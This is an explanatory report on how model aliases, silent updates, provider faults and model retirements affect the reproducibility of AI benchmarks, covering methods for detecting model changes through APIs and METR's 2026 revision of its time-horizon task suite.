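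DeepSeek's API shows why it matters which snapshot an alias points to. The name deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and over nineteen months it pointed to ten documented releases in turn. A researcher who tested deepseek-chat in mid-2024 and again at the end of 2025 would have compared two quite different models under one name. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, so these were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But a reader who finds a score for "deepseek-chat" in a paper needs the date of the test to know which model was tested.

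Providers could tie a public name much more firmly to a specific model. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes whenever they do. Customers can keep using older versions by specifying their codes. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the other companies could offer something similar but have not.

Contracts are another obstacle, since six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", although it publishes more of the information the scorecard covers than almost any other provider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which they could plausibly apply to a benchmark. Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds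 of clause as restrictions, which is a strict reading.

In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a newspaper. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who run benchmarks in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

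### One snapshot, tested a year apart

Facchini tested whether a dated snapshot still gave the same results after a year. The study asked models to act as venture investors, reading a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then deciding whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. One run consisted of 5,400 requests, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles.

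Facchini ran this test on OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later, using byte-for-byte identical prompt files. In 2025, the model gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. In 2026, the gap was €12,966. This was a drop from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts. A preference for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero.

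The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. If every request counts separately, both changes are statistically significant. The stricter analysis treats each of the 36 founder names as one observation, because the result should also hold for other names. In that analysis, none of the nine effects that Facchini tracked changed significantly by itself after correction for testing nine at once, but the nine changes were jointly significant (p = 0.005).

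Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, in October 2026, to check how much results ordinarily vary between runs. For GPT-4.1, this third run did not differ detectably from the second. For four of the nine effects, including the elite-university and French-name effects, the change over the year was at least four times as large as the change over five weeks. For three others it was less than twice as large, so ordinary variation could explain those yearly changes. One repeat gives only a rough idea of how much runs usually differ.

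The October run included five other models as well. The table gives the advantage of elite-university founders in standard deviations.

| Model requested | September 2026 | October 2026 | Significant on the stricter analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
| Mistral Large (December 2025 version) | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
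| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, then 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | Not tested |

Claude Fable 5.1 changed most clearly, but something about the service may well have been different on the day of the October run. The first fifth of that run took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, and the model's answers to identical prompts varied much more than in September. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that comparing only two runs can be misleading. Its preference halved in five weeks, but it had also risen within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini therefore attributes the change to instability in the model rather than drift.

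The Gemini row compares two different models. Google made its redirect between the two runs and announced it in its changelog. Facchini requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by its own name in October, but a tester who kept requesting gemini-3.7-flash and didn't read the changelog could have reported the difference between the two models as a change in a single model.

Facchini's software did not store the model name that OpenAI's API returned in 2025, which weakens the comparison over a year. The evidence that the 2025 answers came from GPT-4.1 is the program that requested them. Readers also cannot tell from the answers which layer changed.

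The study measured bias in simulated investment decisions, so it gives no reason to think that GPT-4.1 got better or worse at mathematics or programming. A small change in the model's output probabilities may shift its preference between two nearly identical founders but leave most correct answers correct. The finding that a dated identifier does not guarantee the same output a year later still applies to capability tests. A tester comparing a new release with GPT-4.1 would do better to rerun GPT-4.1 while the snapshot is still available than to rely on an old score.

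### How outsiders detect a change

A model's answers to the same prompts can differ even when nobody has swapped the model, so checking for exact matches is not a reliable way to detect a swap. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several services that host Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with random word choice switched off. They also ran the same models on their own machines with the same settings, and the outputs never matched exactly. Asking a model what it is does not help much either. The models in the study could name their family and developer but rarely their size or precision, and a system prompt could make a Gemma or Mistral model claim to be Llama.

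Testers can instead repeat a benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4, and compare the scores. This reveals large changes but can miss quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit numbers. The loss can be larger. On a mathematics test, the much smaller Llama-3-8B dropped from 20.4% in its original form to 15.2% in its 8-bit version. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

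Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole samples of answers, with no need to decide which answers are correct. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the API, and several more from a reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy on the tester's own machine. For a closed model, it has to be an earlier sample from the same API. The test then measures how far apart the two sets are:

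D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the API, k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over all such pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, as do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 17. Then D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero.

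To see whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates D. The tester does this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a distance of 6 or more.

In simulations, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alterations were several kinds of quantization and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test was much worse at detecting whether a model used 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

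In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven versions gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. These included all the versions hosted by Perplexity, one of which gave answers about as different from the original Llama-3-8B's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

All of Together AI's versions passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company, and the researchers published their software so that others can repeat the tests. The results are two years old and may no longer describe these hosts. A hosted model that failed is not necessarily worse, because the distance between two sets of answers was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on programming problems.

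The test works less well when the change is subtle or affects only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that, for smaller models, it detected an 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, often barely above the 5% expected by chance. It worked better on larger models, but lost statistical power when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats such mixtures as a separate problem and estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute.

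A pass is therefore weak evidence that a service is genuine. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point about unofficial resellers of well-known models. It applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers, and at one of them the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official models' answers. But a pass means only that the test found no difference on the sampled prompts.

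### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs return more than text. Along with each token, they give the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest candidates. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers for a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. After ten such requests, they average the values for each candidate token. Later they do the same again and calculate

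S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where m is the number of candidate tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i. The same kind of shuffling shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. Averages are necessary because the log probabilities fluctuate even when the service is stable.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some with only one step of further training. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

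| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test on samples of answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The researchers were testing their own method, and they deliberately made many of the changes very small, which favours a sensitive test. This hardly matters for anyone who wants to monitor a service continuously, because the difference in cost is so large. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and detected, for example, nine likely changes among the 14 models they followed at Fireworks and eleven among the 71 at Chutes.

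The method can't show which layer changed or whether the answers became worse. It also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. GPT-4.1 did, so someone who had recorded its log probabilities from September 2025 might have been able to date the change that Facchini could only narrow down to a one-year period.

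A newer method gets by with text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. A model turns its internal score zᵢ for each token into a probability by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, so that each appears half the time, and an update then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 50.2% to 49.8%, which nobody would notice. At 0.01, it becomes 73% to 27%, and a modest number of repeats reveals it. If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature has the opposite effect: the model returns that token every time, before and after the update.

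To find useful prompts, the tester sends many random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first output token varies across the three tries. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services in the study, which covered 131 hosted models. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the method costs one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. But the tester must be able to lower the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's newest API version do not allow, so the method may be hard to use on some of the models that testers most want to watch.

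All of these tests look from outside for signs of a change. Cai and colleagues discuss a way for providers to prove what they are running, using chips with a protected area that can certify which program and weights are inside it. In a trial with Llama-3-8B on one chip, this protection reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, although the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider would have to agree to take part.

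### Faults that providers confirmed

Some complaints that a model has become worse are correct. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, according to the company's account, which Chauvin and colleagues cite. Routing errors sent requests to misconfigured servers, and at the peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users who thought during those weeks that Claude had become less reliable could have been correct, even though its name had not changed and Anthropic had announced no new version.

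An ordinary benchmark could easily have missed a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of 200 tasks, and a fault affects 16% of the tasks and spoils half of the answers to them that would have been right. The score falls by 4.8 points, less than the 5.5-point margin of error in the earlier example with 200 tasks. People who use a model for long jobs are more likely to run into the fault. If each request independently has a 16% chance of hitting it, a job that takes ten requests has an 83% chance of hitting it at least once.

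OpenAI has since confirmed two smaller faults, the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's extended thinking time and the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol. Users who noticed either problem had found a real fault in the service, even though the model itself may not have changed.

People also complain about a model when nothing has changed, so a wave of complaints justifies a test but cannot replace one. If repeating earlier prompts confirms a change, the tester should postpone any comparison between releases, or rerun it once the provider has explained or fixed the problem.

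## How older models are retired and what is lost

Testers can rerun an older model alongside a newer one only while a company still serves the older one. Companies withdraw hosted models on their own schedules, often within a year or two of release.

### From release to retirement

Anthropic may label a model as legacy before deprecating it. A legacy model receives no more updates and might be deprecated later. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it recommends a replacement. OpenAI also recommends replacements, but its current policy has no legacy stage.

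For each current model, Anthropic gives a tentative earliest retirement date, about a year after release. Of its retired models, Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year and Claude Opus 4 for 13 months. OpenAI kept its June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 running until October 23, 2026, but it will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, just 16 months after release. Previews, which companies offer before or instead of a stable version, can be retired much sooner. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations*, the Gemini 3 Pro preview was released on November 18, 2025, and shut down on March 9, 2026, less than four months later.

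The table shows how much warning customers get. It combines the companies' own pages with Facchini's review of provider documents from October 2026.

| Provider or host | Minimum notice it states | Notice in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | Six months for GPT-5, three for GPT-4.1 |
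| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Google | None for stable models, two weeks for previews | Three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | Six months for generally available models, one month for others | Three months for Mistral Large (November 2024 version) |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Only the removal date is on record for DeepSeek V3.1 |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in only two cases, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large, and in both the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a faster schedule for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice for GPT-4.1. Two cases are too few to show that providers generally break their promises, and OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5. Anthropic gave at least 60 days' notice for every model on its list of past deprecations,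 which goes back to 2024.

Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, which it deprecated in 2025, each had about six months' notice. The models it deprecated in 2026 had 60 to 62 days, except Claude Mythos Preview, which does not yet have an announced retirement date. Two months is enough time for a tester to run a prepared set of tasks, but it may be too short for a research group that still has to design a study and find funding.

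These promises also have little legal weight. Facchini found that Anthropic's 60-day commitment appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and that Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time. No company in the review promises a year's notice, so a tester planning to repeat a test after twelve months can't rely on notice periods alone. Models can also become temporarily unavailable without being deprecated. Facchini records that the Claude Fable 5 line was unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026.

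New users may lose access to a model before its official retirement date. Google Cloud blocks them from a stable model one month before it retires. On September 18, 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models in its API to people who had actively used them before, though it said the models were not deprecated. A researcher who had never used Gemini 2.5 Pro could then no longer adopt it as a baseline. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, Google announced deprecations and automatic routing for the 2.5 models on December 1. Automatic routing can send requests for an old model to a different one, so the old name still works.

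The companies' main reason for retiring models is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in proportion to their number, and that the company has to retire old models to make room for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites declining use for some older models. For others, it cites better reliability and an easier choice for developers. The cost argument is plausible because even a little-used model needs chips that hold its weights. But neither company gives figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much keeping one more old model would cost.

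### Two withdrawals that OpenAI partly reversed

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, a model for writing computer programs, that Thursday. In *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan reported 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. This number only roughly indicates how many studies depended on the model, because some of the papers may only have mentioned it, and the count leaves out any studies that used it without naming it in the abstract or that appeared elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the count was probably too low.

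Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument was that, without the original model, no one can tell why a study repeated on a newer model gives a different result. The original paper may have been wrong, or the two models may simply behave differently. OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5, but Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that it did worse than Codex in some settings.

After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex. They had to fill in a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that the newer models would stay available for long, because OpenAI then promised to keep their snapshots for only three months. They were too pessimistic about this, since one GPT-4 snapshot from that year lasted more than three years.

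The second case began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Dated snapshots of GPT-4o kept working in the API even on the days when ChatGPT users could not select the model, so researchers could still give it new tasks. On February 17, 2026, after three months' notice, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version that ChatGPT used. It removed the May 2024 snapshot on October 23 and has scheduled the remaining two, from August and November 2024, to shut down on January 14, 2027.

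Testers have until mid-January to try GPT-4o on new tasks through OpenAI's API. They can no longer test the service that ChatGPT users had in 2025, which included the model version that the alias pointed to and the hidden instructions that came with it.

### What retirement makes impossible

Published scores remain after a model is retired, and so do any answers that someone saved. A tester who kept the answers can grade them again if the first scoring rule turns out to be faulty. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's programs and resubmitted them. An average score alone doesn't allow regrading, or a paired comparison with a newer model, which requires task-by-task results. In the earlier example with 200 tasks, losing the paired comparison widened the margin of error from 5.5 points to 9.4.

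Even with complete records, nobody can give a retired model a new task, a corrected version of a badly worded question, or a better prompt, or run it ten more times to reduce noise.

Anthropic retired Claude 1 on November 6, 2024, so outsiders cannot test it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Little is lost in this case, because Claude 1 would almost certainly have scored close to zero. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out 20 months after Claude 1 was retired, scored only 7.8% in the Standard harness. More is lost when the retired model would have solved a third or a half of a new test, because that score would have shown how far later models had come.

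The replacements that companies recommend may not be comparable with the old model either. Anthropic now names Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude 1, but it was released in October 2025, eleven months after Claude 1 became unavailable, so no customer could have run the two side by side. OpenAI also revises its recommendations. It listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in August 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. Two customers who compared GPT-5 with its recommended replacement, one in August and one in November, would have measured different amounts of progress.

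Retirement has also left the 2023 argument about GPT-4 unsettled, because settling it would require running new prompts on both the March and June snapshots. Both were available for more than two and a half years after the argument began. According to OpenAI, the March snapshot shut down on March 26, 2026, and the June one was to follow on October 23. Researchers who return to the question now have to use answers that others saved.

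A retired model's scores also reflect the testing methods of its time. If OpenAI had retired GPT-5.6 Sol before trying the two settings that nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, only the lower score would be on record. Later models tested with the better settings would then have seemed to improve on Sol more than they did.

Facchini's investment study gives some idea of how misleading an old result can be. The study compared four models from 2025 with their successors, but GPT-4.1 was the only older model still available under its identifier, so only one comparison could use runs from the same day. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave founders from elite universities €24,987 more than other founders, while GPT-4.1 gave them €12,966 more, a gap of €12,021 between the models. With GPT-4.1's 2025 result of €16,950, the gap would have been €8,037, a third smaller.

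The gap between the two models is uncertain because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. But the calculation shows that an old score can be a poor substitute for a new run, even with identical prompts. For the Google, DeepSeek and Mistral models, Facchini could not separate the effect of the new model from whatever else had changed in a year.

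The old results were not a reliable guide to the successors either. Both DeepSeek models favoured founders from elite universities, but V3.1 did so mainly in the amounts it gave, and V4 Pro mainly in its decisions to invest. V3.1 funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave them €30,435 more. V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more.

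### How many old models are still available

Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Together AI removed DeepSeek V3.1 from its standard service on May 14, 2026, Mistral retired its model on May 31, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1. OpenAI has set GPT-4.1's shutdown for January 14, 2027, 16 months after the first test. Facchini chose widely used models from different regions, and four are too few to estimate a survival rate. Researchers with enough hardware can still run the DeepSeek and Mistral models, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash, because only DeepSeek and Mistral published the weights.

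A larger study from October 2026 seems more encouraging at first, because all 23 models it tested were still accessible on September 13, 2026. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) had the models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, then tested how well software could tell the rewrites from the originals. The models ranged from GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot to one released in August 2026.

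But Nakajima and Mizuno had included OpenAI's models only if they were still accessible, so it is unsurprising that all of them worked. GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot was already unavailable. Fourteen of the 23 models ran through OpenAI's API, and according to the company's lists, three of these were due to shut down on October 23, less than six weeks after the check. By April 1, 2027, eight of the fourteen will have reached their shutdown dates. The other nine models were open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, which Nakajima and Mizuno ran themselves. They recorded the exact revision of each set of weights, so other researchers who obtain the same files can run the same models.

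Without the older models, the study could not have shown that detection of model-rewritten abstracts failed suddenly at a few releases rather than declining steadily over time. Its detectors were programs trained to recognise these abstracts, with thresholds set so that they wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written ones. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but the share fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

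Measuring instruments can be retired too. In the same study, Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram retired that version on September 30, 2026, after the researchers had finished. If a later study tests a new language model with a newer version of Pangram, a change in the miss rate could come from the language model or from the detector.

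### What testers and companies can do

The cheapest precaution is to run the old model while it still works and save everything it returns. A useful archive includes the full answers from several attempts at each task, along with the prompts, settings and identifiers. Nakajima and Mizuno kept 91,953 rewrites, and anyone with a copy can use them to test a future detector on GPT-4's prose without access to GPT-4.

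After a model is retired, its saved answers cover only the questions that someone thought to ask in time. Testers can partly get around this by writing a large private set of tasks, running the old model on all of them during its notice period, and giving the same tasks to later models. They should include tasks that the old model fails, so that they can measure improvement in later models. They can't try new prompts on the old model after the shutdown, so it is worth trying several beforehand.

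Testers can also look for a second host. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days longer than Anthropic's own API. Abraham and Bucknall describe a longer gap for Cohere's command-r-03-2024, whose scheduled end date on Bedrock was 338 days after Cohere's retirement date. A second host gives testers extra months, but it can use different filters and settings, and it will eventually retire the model too. A tester who plans to switch should run the same tasks on both services before the first one retires the model, to see whether the results match.

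OpenAI also says developers can pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but only "in some cases" and through its sales team, so researchers with small budgets can hardly count on it.

Access programmes for researchers cost the company less than a fully public service because fewer people use the model. However, the company chooses who gets access and for how long, as OpenAI did with Codex. Anthropic has tried a more generous version with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of Anthropic's chat application can still choose the model and that others can request access through the API. The company intends to approve these requests liberally but makes no similar promise for other models.

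Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT because people missed it. Popularity is a poor basis for choosing models to measure progress, because a long record of improvement requires ordinary models from regular intervals, including ones whose retirement nobody protests.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model it uses extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic said that retiring models restricts research on them, is a loss to users attached to them, and may pose risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. Storing weights is cheap compared with serving a model, and a stored model could later be brought back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*,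 praised the promise as more than he had seen from other AI companies but also wanted practical access to old models.

Storing a retired model's weights prevents its permanent loss, but outside testers still need access to run new tasks on it. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has not given a date. It could help researchers sooner by running their tests for them on retired models, or by reopening the models for a few weeks each year. Either option would cost less than continuous service, though researchers would have to trust Anthropic to run their tests properly if it chose the first.

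Open-weight models avoid the problem of retirement because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended them in 2023 as a way to make research repeatable. The tester has to pay for the hardware to run the model, but only while a test is running. This can still be expensive for a large model.

An open-weight model can also serve as a fixed reference for closed ones. A tester might run Llama 3.1 on every new set of tasks and measure how far ahead of it each closed model is. But the reference model's results cannot replace missing results for a closed model. To show that GPT-6.1 Sol is further ahead of Llama 3.1 than GPT-5 was on a set of tasks, someone has to run GPT-5 on those tasks before OpenAI shuts it down.

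## Joining old and new results into one trend

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-4 snapshot between those dates, and many of GPT-4's scores come from tests on which newer models get nearly everything right. Researchers have to join results from different tests to draw one line through three and a half years of releases, and the slope depends partly on how they join them.

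### When models solve nearly everything

A hard test can stop being useful in little more than a year. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that models solve too much of it for their scores to distinguish strong models from slightly stronger ones.

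A test is just as uninformative when models solve none of its problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Tier 4 could therefore track the best models for about 14 months, and a trend that starts with GPT-4 needs easier tests for its early years.

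Even the two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a corrected set of 43 problems replaced the original 50 in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but measuring the gain exactly would require running the best model of July 2025 on the corrected problems.

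### How METR computes a time horizon

One way to connect easy tests with hard ones is to measure every task by how long it takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced such a measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

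METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. A model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

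METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR gives each task less weight the larger its family of similar tasks. A family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

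The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster. It is also not the longest task the model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it that way before giving the correct method. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

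METR fits a separate curve for each model against the time humans take to do the tasks, so two models can be compared even if they attempted different tasks. The comparison works only if tasks that take humans an hour in one version of the suite are about as hard for models as hour-long tasks in the next.

### The change of test suite in January 2026

In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and its test software at the same time. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and it revised another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

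METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that had one. Some of the others were no longer public, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Two of the 14, o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, have new estimates only because METR ran them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them.

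METR's comparison lists old and new values for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

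The revision lowered the horizon estimates for both versions of GPT-4 and raised them for all the newer models. GPT-5's estimated horizon went from 16 to 59 times as long as GPT-4 1106's. Every estimate has a wide margin of error (GPT-5's new one runs from about two to eight hours), and six of the seven new values lie within the old margins. The seventh, GPT-4 1106's, falls just below its old margin.

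Because the two ends of the series moved in opposite directions, the trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with three old values carried over |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 165 days means the horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year, and one of 131 days means it grows 6.9-fold. The new figure for the period since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns that this is not very reassuring, because the interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

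The long trend appears unchanged, but METR could only calculate it by reusing the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If those models had also done worse on the new tasks, as GPT-4 did, the line since 2019 would be steeper too. The agreement at 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the new suite doesn't change the long trend.

### Tasks, software or missing models?

To measure the effect of the new software, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both programs. The table gives the models' horizons in minutes.

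| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of software makes almost no difference on the new tasks but matters more on the old ones. GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 ran only on the old tasks. Sonnet's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while Opus's was 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, but neither difference was statistically significant.

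The revision can't be divided neatly into a part due to tasks and a part due to software, because the size of each part depends on which change is made first. For o3, changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and then changing the software adds 3. Changing the software first takes away 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. For GPT-4o, whichever change comes first appears to cause most of the drop. METR concludes that the software change had a relatively small effect overall, which the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 support better than those for GPT-4o.

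The March 2023 version of GPT-4 allows a cleaner comparison because METR had run it on the new tasks in the old software. Inspect therefore cannot have caused its 35% drop, which must come from the new tasks, ordinary variation between runs, or both.

The missing models seem to matter less. METR's old and new doubling times since 2023 come from overlapping but different sets of models, so the selection could explain some of the change. As a rough check, a straight line can be fitted to the logarithm of the horizons against release date for only the seven models that have both values. The doubling time is about 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new ones, a reduction of about 21%, the same as in METR's own figures. Seven points make a crude trend, but the result suggests that the tasks caused most of the change.

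METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better, but the doubling time of 131 days was measured on these tasks, and another set could give a different figure.

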